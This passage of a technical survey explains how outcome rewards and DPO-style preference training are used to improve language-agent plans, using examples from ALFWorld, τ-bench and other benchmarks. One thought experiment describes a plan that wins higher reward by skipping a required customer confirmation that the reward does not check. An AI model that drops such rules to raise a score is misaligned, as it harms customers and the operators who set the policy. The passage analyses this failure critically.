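# Using outcome rewards to learn preferences over plans for language agents

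## Language agents, plans and outcome rewards

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions in an environment and reading the results. The environment may be a simulated house, a shopping website, a software repository or a customer database. Many agents write a plan before they act, which is a short text that states the steps or subgoals to carry out. To train a model to write better plans, developers need a way to compare them. They commonly have an agent carry out each plan and then score how the task ends. This score is the outcome reward, and the model is trained to imitate the plan with the higher reward.

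Research on planning is much older than language models. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical definition, in which a solution to a planning problem is a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal state. Anyone with an exact model of the environment can check such a sequence without carrying it out. Language agents write looser plans in ordinary text. These plans leave out details that the agent discovers only by acting, so there is usually no direct way to check them.

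### A household task

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, introduced a text version of a simulated house. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "open", "take" and "heat". One ALFWorld task appears as an example in a paper on training agents to plan in pseudocode, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PGPO*. The instruction lists 24 places in a kitchen, among them ten cabinets, a fridge, a microwave and a dining table, and ends with the goal: "heat some apple and put it in diningtable". A plan for it in plain English has six steps:

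1. Look for the apple.
2. Take it.
3. Go to the microwave or another suitable appliance.
4. Heat the apple there.
5. Go to the dining table.
6. Put the heated apple on the table.

No step includes the apple's location, because the instruction does not give it. The executor, the model or person that carries out the plan, has to look for it. Suppose the apple is in the fridge. The executor types "go to fridge 1" and reads that the fridge is closed. It types "open fridge 1" and reads a list of the contents, which includes an apple. It takes the apple, goes to the microwave and types "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", and the environment confirms that the apple is hot. Two more commands bring the apple to the dining table, for a total of seven commands and a reward of 1.

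The same plan can also end in failure. *PGPO* gives an agent at most 20 steps for an ALFWorld task. Checking a closed cabinet takes two steps, one to go there and one to open it, so an executor that begins with ten closed cabinets has no steps left for the fridge and gets a reward of 0. Agents' first moves vary in logs from nearly identical tasks. An agent in *SAPO* (2026) went to the dining table first and saw bread, an egg and a lettuce there, but no apple. Another, in *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024), tried the fridge first and then found its apple on the dining table.

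In the example, the plan is the six lines of text. A run is one attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations. The outcome reward is a single score for the whole run, given only at the end. One plan can lead to many trajectories, and very different trajectories can earn the same reward. For instance, an executor gets 0 whether it puts a cold apple on the table or never finds an apple.

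### Who writes the plan and who carries it out

In some systems the planner and the executor are separate models. The planner reads the task and writes a plan, which goes into the executor's prompt. *MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup, with a small planner whose plans can go to any executor. The prompt describes the plan as something that may be helpful, so the executor is free to ignore it.

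In other systems, a single model both plans and acts. The agents in *PGPO* write their plan as part of their first thought and then act. The plan stays in their context as part of their earlier output.

The same expression covers both arrangements. Write $u$ for the task instruction, $p$ for the plan, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ for the observation that follows it. The probability that the system writes plan $p$ and then takes actions $a_1$ to $a_n$, given the observations along the way, is

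$$\pi_{\text{plan}}(p \mid u)\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid u, p, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The first factor comes from the planner and the product from the executor. If these are separate models, developers can train the planner and leave the executor unchanged. If one model does both jobs, both factors come from the same parameters, so training that changes how the model plans may also change how it acts. A later improvement in the reward could then come from either change.

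### Where the rewards come from

Five test environments recur in this research, and they compute their rewards differently. ALFWorld gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task within the step limit and 0 otherwise.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the request's requirements that the purchase meets. For example, if the customer asks for a waterproof, soft-soled, black-and-blue sneaker within a price limit, a sneaker that meets every requirement except the price limit earns 0.75.

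*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has agents carry out elementary-school science experiments in a text environment, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. Its score also runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the agent reaches subgoals.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 real problem reports from Python software projects. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests used to check it, and the edit counts only if every test passes. Researchers often use SWE-bench Verified, a revision that OpenAI made with the benchmark's creators because some of the original tests were too specific and some problem descriptions too vague (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024).

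In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent serves a customer played by another language model. The reward is 1 if the shop's or airline's database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything necessary, and 0 otherwise.

Several of these environments are old for the field, but researchers still use them. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld appear in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), and τ-bench appears in *Counsel* (2026).

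### How a model learns from examples and comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the post-training of language models into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Researchers have applied all three to agents that plan.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect tasks with good plans and adjust the model to make those plans more probable. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The training loss for a task $u$ with example plan $p$ is $-\log \pi(p \mid u)$, which falls as the plan becomes more probable. This training includes no examples of plans to avoid.

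Preference training supplies both. Its unit is the preference pair, which consists of two plans or trajectories for the same task, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". To learn from such pairs, a method needs an assumption about how labels relate to quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $s(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

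$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)}+e^{s(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The hidden score is different from the outcome reward. It is a quantity that the method infers from the labels.

The older procedure first trained a separate model to estimate these scores and then used reinforcement learning to raise them, with a penalty for straying far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually known as DPO. They started from the formula for the best possible model under that penalty and solved it for the score. The score turns out to be $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the new model's probability for the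 output over the original model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate scoring model. With $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ as a short name for the ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

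Here $x$ is the prompt, which for a planner contains the task instruction, $y_w$ is the chosen output, and $y_l$ is the rejected output. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

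Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen plan for the apple task a probability of 0.01 and the rejected plan 0.02. (Real plans have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) The two models are identical at the start of training, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. If training then raises the chosen plan to 0.02 and lowers the rejected one to 0.01, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms differ by 1.386. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Xiong and colleagues use, the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.139)=0.626$. Further training keeps raising the chosen plan's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

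The loss does not depend on how much better the chosen plan did, so a plan that succeeded in all five runs while the other succeeded in none counts the same as one that won by three to two. It depends only on the gap between the two plans, which can widen even while the chosen plan becomes less probable. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues, in *PGPO*, add the supervised loss on the chosen output. Without it, the average reward of their Llama-2-7B agent in ALFWorld's familiar rooms fell from 76.4 to 69.3 on a scale of 100.

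Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), trains a model without preference pairs. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

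### Why developers judge plans by results

People could compare plans by reading them, and DPO's inventors had human comparisons in mind. Xiong and colleagues use outcomes instead because judgements from people or a strong AI model cost money and may not match what helps a particular agent in a particular environment. In one of their examples, a plan to fetch two pillows from the side table reads sensibly because the room has a side table, but the pillows are on the armchair. Running the plan exposes this mistake, which a reader who has not seen the room could not catch.

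Outcome rewards still require some human work. Crowd workers wrote WebShop's 12,087 instructions. For τ-bench, the designers rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final database state was correct, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find faulty ones. But this work happens only once. Afterwards, a developer can score any number of plans using only computation, without anyone reading them.

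An outcome reward scores the whole run, so it doesn't show how much the plan contributed. Cao and colleagues print two attempts at putting a pencil on a shelf. One agent wrote a plan, went straight to the desk, found a pencil there and finished in four actions with a reward of 1. The other agent, trained by a different method, began without a list of steps, searched shelves and drawers until its time ran out, and got a reward of 0. Cao and colleagues credit the plan with the quick find. But the plan's first step is only to locate a pencil among the candidate places. The agent first mentions the desk in the thought that follows the plan, and it might have had that thought anyway. The central question is when a good result shows that the plan was good, and the answer depends on assumptions about the comparison, the executor and the reward.

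## What makes a plan good, and what a final reward must satisfy to show it

People can call a plan good in at least four senses:

1. Its result was good: one run with the plan earned a high outcome reward.
2. Its plan value is high: a given executor earns a high reward on average when it attempts the task with the plan. For a task instruction $u$, a plan $p$ and a reward $r$, plan value is $Q(p)=\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid u,p,\text{executor}\,]$.
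3. Its gain is positive: plan value exceeds the no-plan baseline, which is the same executor's average reward on the same task without a plan. Writing $\varnothing$ for no plan, the gain is $G(p)=Q(p)-Q(\varnothing)$.
4. It is sound: it was a reasonable choice given what the planner knew when it wrote the plan.

### How the four senses come apart

Plan value is the mean of the distribution of results, and the result of one run is a single draw from that distribution. If the executor in the apple task finds the apple in time in seven out of ten runs, plan value is 0.7, whatever happens in any one run.

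A high plan value may come more from the executor than from the plan. Xiong and colleagues gave the same plans to several executors in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms. With plans from a planner that had received only supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.9 on a scale of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.3. Without plans, Qwen averaged 75.4 and Llama 28.4. Plan value was much higher with Qwen, but the gain from the plans was −1.5 points for Qwen and +14.9 for Llama.

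When two plans share a task and an executor, the baseline cancels, so $G(p_1)-G(p_2)=Q(p_1)-Q(p_2)$. Gain and plan value then rank the plans identically, but the difference does not show whether either plan is better than no plan, since the better plan may score higher only because the other did harm.

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) measured a similar effect on agents' choices, using pairs of plans for customer-service tasks that were identical except for which of two records to read first. On retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna read record A first in 90.89% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan. The A-first plan therefore raised the share by about 91 percentage points compared with the B-first plan, but by only 6 compared with no plan. In a separate set of 20 retail tasks, reversing the order of the customer's account list cut the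 share of no-plan runs that read A first from 96.7% to zero. This increased the effect of the same A-first plan, relative to no plan, from 3.3 points to 100.

A plan can also have a high success rate when its gain is negative. In complete runs of 12 travel, messaging, email and banking tasks, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in all 36 runs without a plan and in 31 of 36 (86%) with an A-first plan. A reader who saw only the runs with the plan would miss the drop.

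A sound plan can have a lower plan value than an unsound one, and it can have little gain. Suppose a planner writes "look in the fridge first" because people often keep apples there, but in this kitchen the apple is in cabinet 9. A plan that names cabinet 9 as a blind guess has the higher plan value. A sound plan may also have no gain because the agent would have done the same without it. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that software agents went through many of the standard phases of fixing a bug even when their prompt contained no plan, so a sensible list of those phases may have little gain.

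### Outcome bias

How sound a decision was can also differ from how well it turned out, and people have trouble judging the two separately. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result, even when the judge learns nothing about the decision from that result. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested for it. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision twice, with other cases in between. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in the other.

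The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven such pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%. Near the end, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

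The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the case described, so Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel in another experiment. A man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The first experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Among the few dozen people who said that the outcome should not count, the gap was smaller, at 1.71 against 0.96.

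Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which an outcome is proper evidence about a decision. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. In the second, a series of similar decisions lets people learn the odds, as when drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition teaches them something about the deck. A developer who runs a plan many times learns the odds in the same way, though a single run is only about as informative as a single card.

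Language models can make a related error. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson for future runs. A new session of the same model then chose a tool after receiving the full record of past runs, a report of the failure and the lesson. Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent, and five models showed little or no effect. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect.

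### Judging a plan without its outcome

Outcome bias is a reason to hide the result from whoever judges a plan's soundness. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with Agent GPA, a framework for finding faults in agents' goals, plans and actions. It uses a separate language-model judge for each kind of fault. The plan-quality judge scores a plan from 0 to 3 using "the context and tools available at the moment of its creation". It checks whether the plan picks suitable tools from those on offer, uses them as their descriptions require and avoids looking up facts that the prompt already contains. Its instructions forbid any mention of what the agent did afterwards.

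If the agent revises its plan midway, the judge may read the error messages and tool outputs that came before the revision. This fits the definition of soundness, because the planner had this information when it wrote the new plan.

Jia and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 59 records of a web-research agent. After they merged the two middle scores, the judge and human scores matched on 69.5% of the records. On the original four-point scale, the scores were within one point of each other on 96.6% of the records, with a correlation of 0.67. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50. Agreement was higher for the judge of plan adherence, which checks whether the agent followed its plan, at 86.4% with a correlation of 0.92.

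The plan-quality judge was also the least consistent of the six when Jia and colleagues ran it five times on the same records. It scored 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, and an automated rewrite of its instructions raised this to 0.81. Human experts had marked 281 errors in these records, but only 14 concerned plan quality. The judge caught ten of those 14, but the sample is too small to tell us much about how well it recognises an unsound plan.

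Another weakness is that the judge receives the whole record, including the execution, and is told to ignore the execution. Baron and Hershey's students believed they should ignore outcomes, but this did little to stop outcomes from affecting their judgments. Giving the judge only the task, the tools and the plan would be safer.

### Six premises

A developer who trains on outcome rewards usually has no verdict on soundness. The reasoning runs from reward to quality: plan A earned more than plan B, so plan A is better. This inference can draw on six premises:

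1. The executor tried both plans under the same conditions.
2. There were enough runs.
3. The plan affected what the agent did.
4. Credit falls on the steps that earned it.
5. The executor in the test resembles the one that will use the plan.
6. The reward measures what the developer wanted.

Few conclusions need all six.

| Conclusion | Premises needed |
|---|---|
| Having plan A's text in the prompt, instead of plan B's, raises this executor's average reward on this task | 1, 2 |
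| Plan A is better than no plan for this executor | 1, 2, with no-plan runs as the comparison |
| Plan A wins because its steps are better | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Plan A also earns more with a different executor | 1, 2, 5 |
| Plan A achieves more of what the developer wanted | 1, 2, 6 |

The first conclusion is a causal claim, and an experiment can support it directly. Each run $i$ has two potential rewards, $r_i(A)$ if the executor gets plan A and $r_i(B)$ if it gets plan B, and the developer sees only one of them. If chance decides which plan goes to which run, the two groups of runs differ on average only in their plan, so

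$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid \text{assigned }A]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid \text{assigned }B]=\mathbb{E}[r(A)-r(B)]=Q(A)-Q(B).$$

Such experiments are easier with agents than with people because a developer can restart a simulated task from the same state as often as needed.

The equation holds even if the executor carries out none of the plan's steps. Medical researchers reason the same way in intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in their assigned group whether or not they take the drug. It measures the effect of assigning the treatment, which can be much smaller than the effect of taking it. Suppose an executor follows a plan in 40% of runs, following it raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.8, and the plan changes nothing in the other runs. Assigning the plan then raises the success rate by $0.4\times0.3=0.12$. A developer choosing a text for this executor's prompt needs this 12-point figure,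 but it understates how much the steps help when the executor carries them out.

### From the text to its content

A difference in average reward shows that the text had an effect, but attributing that effect to the plan's content requires ruling out other explanations, such as the longer prompt. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, addressed this with a sham plan, comparable to a placebo. On retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they gave the agent either a handwritten plan for its task, a sham plan made of shuffled words from the shop's policy with the same word count and label, or neither.

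In 265 matched pairs of runs, covering four models and 23 tasks, real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over sham plans, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. Runs with sham plans succeeded 1.89 points more often than runs with no plan, but the interval included zero. The benefit of real plans was 13 points in complex tasks and 2 points in simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues counted every run under its assigned condition, including some that ended before the plan reached the agent. Excluding the 25 pairs with such a run raised the estimate only slightly, to 7.50 points.

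The result suggests that the plans helped because of their content rather than their length, with some reservations. Removing either of the two models that benefited most widens the interval to include zero. Shuffled words are also a weak comparison, since any readable and relevant text might beat them. A coherent but unhelpful plan would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues also do not have a full record of what the plans' author knew while writing them. If the author had seen how the tasks turn out, the plans could raise rewards without being sound in the sense above.

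Even when a plan clearly outperforms a sham plan, the result shows only that the plan as a whole helped. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that experimenters can usually assign only whole texts at random, so to estimate the effect of one feature, they must assume that the text's other influential features are unrelated to it. Plans easily break this assumption. If the plans that mention the fridge also tend to be shorter, either feature could explain their higher rewards. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by changing only the words in each plan that set the priority.

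This matters for training because a planner will write new plans for new tasks. DPO makes the whole chosen plan more probable relative to the rejected one, including wording that did not affect the reward. If the useful part was the advice to check the fridge, the planner should give the same advice for other kitchens, but the comparison alone does not separate that advice from the rest of the text.

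### Four thought experiments

**The lucky plan.** Plan A succeeds in 30% of runs and plan B in 60%. A developer runs each plan once and prefers whichever succeeds. Plan A alone succeeds with probability $0.3\times0.4=0.12$, plan B alone with probability $0.6\times0.7=0.42$, and otherwise they tie. The worse plan wins 22% of the comparisons that have a winner. Premise 2 fails here, but more runs would fix this. With 50 runs of each plan, B would almost always succeed more often.

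More runs on the same task cannot show that the plan naming cabinet 9 is a guess. If the apple stays in the same place, that plan can win every time, and all six premises can hold. It is the better plan for that kitchen, but it is not sound. Only testing the planner in a wider range of kitchens would reveal the guessing, because a planner that cannot see the apple will not keep naming the right cabinet. Average reward over many varied tasks is therefore better evidence of a planner's soundness than any number of runs on one task.

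Suppose an executor ignores its plan and succeeds in half of its runs. A developer tests two plans five times each and prefers the one with more successes. The numbers of successes differ in about 75% of such comparisons, so most pairs get a preference label even though neither plan affected the outcome. With more runs, the two success rates would converge and no longer support the false preference.

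Suppose one plan contains the phrase "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". The executor ignores the plan's steps but copies the command's format, so it makes fewer typing errors and earns a higher average reward. This is a good reason to use that text, but it doesn't show that the steps are better. Premise 3 is therefore too weak if it means only that the text had some effect. To support a claim about the steps, it must also require that the agent acted on them.

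**The sound plan and the weak executor.** An agent must find out whether a fork conducts electricity. Plan A is to build a circuit and test the fork, and plan B is to guess from the material. A strong executor averages 0.9 with plan A, but a weak one keeps connecting the wires wrongly and averages 0.1. Both average 0.5 with plan B. A developer who tests with the weak executor will prefer plan B, which is the right choice for that executor. Giving plan B to the strong executor as well is a mistake, because it lowers that executor's average reward from 0.9 to 0.5. Premise 5 fails, and more runs with the weak executor would only make the developer more confident in the wrong plan for the strong executor.

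**A plan can earn a higher reward by breaking a rule that the reward doesn't check.** Suppose a shop requires its agents to get a customer's confirmation before they change an order. Plan A skips the confirmation, and plan B includes it. Both usually leave the database in the correct final state, but the extra exchange in plan B gives the agent another chance to make a mistake, so plan A succeeds in 90% of runs and plan B in 80%. Real benchmarks are similar. Zhang and colleagues note that success in τ-bench does not guarantee that the agent fully followed the shop's policy. The first five premises can all hold here, since the agent carries out plan A faithfully and plan A earns its higher reward because it skips the confirmation. Only premise 6 fails, and training on this pair teaches the planner to leave the confirmation out.

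## Turning task outcomes into preferences between plans

The simplest way to get plans to compare is to have the planner write several for one task. An executor then attempts the task several times with each plan, and plans are labeled "chosen" or "rejected" based on their average rewards. Xiong and colleagues' Meta Plan Optimization (MPO) works this way, and later methods have built on it.

### Meta Plan Optimization step by step

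A planner has to write usable plans before anyone can compare them, so MPO begins with supervised fine-tuning. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld include successful demonstrations but no plans, so Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4o each task with its demonstration and asked it to summarise the demonstration as a short plan that would also suit similar tasks. They checked the plans by hand and corrected those that included too much detail about one particular room, called for actions that the environment does not offer, or broke the required format. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of tasks and plans, leaving out the demonstrations because the planner will not have one for a new task.

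The fine-tuned planner then samples five plans for each training task. A second copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which stays frozen (training never changes it), attempts the task five times with each plan in its prompt. The mean reward is an estimate of plan value:

$$\hat{Q}(p)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i .$$

Suppose the planner writes these five plans for the apple task, with the apple in the fridge (the numbers are invented):

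| Plan | How it differs from the others | Successes in five runs | $\hat{Q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says to look wherever an apple is likely to be | 4 | 0.8 |
| B | Says to check the dining table first | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | Says to check the countertops first | 3 | 0.6 |
| D | Says to search every cabinet before looking elsewhere | 1 | 0.2 |
| E | Leaves out the trip to the microwave | 2 | 0.4 |

Plan A has the highest mean and plan D the lowest, so A becomes the chosen plan and D the rejected one. Plans B, C and E go unused. If all five plans had earned the same mean, the task itself would go unused. With ALFWorld's rewards of 0 and 1, such ties happen most often when the executor always succeeds or always fails.

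DPO then trains the planner on the texts of plans A and D. The training data includes none of the 25 trajectories, so the planner learns only from which plan had the higher mean, not from the executor's actions. DPO does not use the size of the difference, so a pair with means of 0.6 and 0.4 would count as much as this one.

The two environments have 4,804 training tasks between them. At 25 runs per task, scoring plans for all of them takes about 120,000 runs.

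### Results of Meta Plan Optimization

Xiong and colleagues tested the planner on familiar and unfamiliar variations of tasks in both environments. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B agent averaged 35.3 out of 100 across the four test sets without a plan and 53.6 with MPO's plans. The largest rise was in ALFWorld's familiar rooms, from 22.9 to 50.0, and the smallest was on ScienceWorld's familiar tasks, from 47.7 to 56.5.

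Fine-tuning the executor on demonstrations raised its average further, to 68.3, but this requires new training for every executor. Giving the fine-tuned executor MPO's plans raised its average again, to 74.5.

These figures reflect both the supervised stage and the preference pairs. To separate the two effects, Xiong and colleagues compared three planners on the unfamiliar test sets. The first had only the supervised stage. The second used rejection sampling, which trains a model only on the better of its own samples. The third was the full MPO planner.

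| Executor and environment | No plan | Supervised | Rejection sampling | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 45.6 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 28.4 | 43.3 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 38.8 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 75.4 | 73.9 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o, ScienceWorld | 56.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 93.3 |

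MPO's planner did best in every row. For Llama in ALFWorld, supervised plans account for 14.9 of the 23.8 points gained, and moving from rejection sampling to preference pairs adds 4.4. In ScienceWorld, supervised plans account for only 3.4 of the 13.3 points gained, so learning from outcomes mattered more there. Training on rejected plans as well as good ones added about five points in ScienceWorld compared with training on good plans alone.

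Some of the differences are small. GPT-4o completes three more of the 134 ALFWorld test tasks with MPO's plans than with supervised plans.

The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's ALFWorld score with supervised plans, mentioned earlier, amounts to only two tasks, but Qwen also scored slightly lower with these plans in ScienceWorld. Training a planner on hand-checked plans from successful demonstrations therefore does not guarantee that the plans it generates will help. With MPO's plans, Qwen scored higher than it did without a plan, although MPO's training did not directly optimize for this. It compares plans only with one another and never runs the executor without a plan.

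In the printed trajectories for the task with two pillows, the supervised plan includes the step "go to sidetable". The executor typed this as a command, but nothing happened because the environment accepts only numbered objects such as "sidetable 1". The executor tried the same command again later and never reached the side table. MPO's plan says to go to where the first pillow may be located. With that plan, the executor listed the likely places, began with "armchair 1" and found both pillows. MPO's plan is better for this executor partly because the executor can't mistake any of it for a command. A planner that learns from such a pair may be learning how to phrase instructions for Llama-3.1-8B as much as how to look for pillows.

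Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the two planners' ALFWorld plans by reading them, and it judged MPO's plans more correct, easier to follow and more consistently formatted. However, their prompt labelled the plans "DPO" and "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) and always put the DPO plan first, so the labels or the order could have influenced the result.

### Preferences about how detailed a plan should be

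MPO leaves the amount of detail in a plan to the planner. *From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the amount of detail as a separate preference. Its planner, AdaPlan-H, first writes a coarse plan and may then add one or two finer versions of the same plan. Simple tasks should get only the coarse version, and harder tasks should get more detail.

No dataset records how much detail a plan needs for each task, so Tan and colleagues used the executor's results to choose the level of detail. GPT-4o wrote five plans per task from a successful demonstration, each with three levels of detail. Keeping only the first level, the first two, or all three gave 15 candidates. The executor, Llama-3.1-8B, attempted the task $K$ times with each candidate. Tan and colleagues selected the candidate with the highest mean reward, breaking ties in favor of fewer levels, and used the selected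 plans for supervised fine-tuning. Task outcomes therefore influenced even the initial planner, whereas MPO's initial examples rely on manual checks.

Preference training then used two kinds of pairs:

- In a level pair, the chosen plan is the winner and the rejected plan is a candidate with a different number of levels.
- In a quality pair, both plans come from the fine-tuned planner and have the same number of levels, and the chosen one earned the higher mean reward. Tan and colleagues sampled only two plans per task for these pairs.

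The two plans in a level pair must also come from different original plans, for a reason that lies in DPO's arithmetic. Suppose the chosen candidate is the coarse version $p_1$ and the rejected one is the same text followed by a finer version $p_2$. With $\rho$ again standing for the new model's probability divided by the reference model's, and leaving aside the marker that ends a text,

$$\log\rho(p_1)-\log\rho(p_1,p_2)=-\log\rho(p_2\mid p_1).$$

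The coarse plan cancels, so training would make its continuation less likely without making the coarse plan itself more likely. Using different originals avoids this, but the plans in a level pair then differ in content as well as in detail, and either could explain a higher reward. Some level pairs may not reflect a difference in reward at all. If a one-level plan and a three-level plan both average 0.8, the tie rule prefers the shorter one, and that preference comes from the designers rather than from the environment's reward.

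### Why length distorts these preferences

The two plans in a level pair nearly always differ in length, and DPO is sensitive to length. A plan's log probability ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer plan has more terms that can change the loss. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) explains that DPO therefore overestimates the implicit reward of a chosen text when it is long and underestimates it when it is short.

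Suppose the chosen plan has 50 tokens and the rejected plan has 200. If training moves the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in the desired direction, the gap between the plans' log-probabilities widens by 2.5, and 2.0 of that comes from making the long plan less likely. As *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, suppressing a long text does not ensure that the model will write the short one instead. When the long plan is the chosen one, most of the change comes from making it more likely. The two cases do not cancel out, and models drift towards longer text. In experiments on chat and summarisation, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that trained models wrote answers longer, on average, than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training data.

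Tan and colleagues' remedy was to add the supervised loss on the chosen plan, as Cao and colleagues do, and to give it the same weight as the DPO loss. This term directly raises the probability of the chosen plan, however short it is. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler approach used in training a family of chat models, which is to discard any pair in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. That would not work for level pairs, because they are meant to teach the difference in length.

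### Results of the hierarchical planner

Tan and colleagues compared AdaPlan-H with MPO using five executors on four test sets, and AdaPlan-H earned the higher average reward in 18 of the 20 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, it scored 59.0 out of 100 against MPO's 52.2. On ScienceWorld's unfamiliar tasks, the two scored nearly the same, at 55.3 and 54.6.

Training with only one kind of pair gave mixed results. On ALFWorld's familiar rooms, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 48.8. Adding only level pairs lowered the score to 46.1, adding only quality pairs left it nearly unchanged at 48.6, and the full method, which uses both, raised it to 54.3. This set has 140 tasks, so the smaller gaps amount to a handful of tasks. On ScienceWorld, level pairs alone raised the score from 51.0 to 55.3, and the full method reached 58.8.

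Varying the amount of detail saves text, but the evidence that it improves scores is also mixed. A planner that always wrote three levels of detail scored 50.8 in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, well below AdaPlan-H. But on ScienceWorld it scored 62.6 on familiar tasks and 56.0 on unfamiliar ones, both above AdaPlan-H's 58.8 and 55.3.

### Labelling a plan together with its execution

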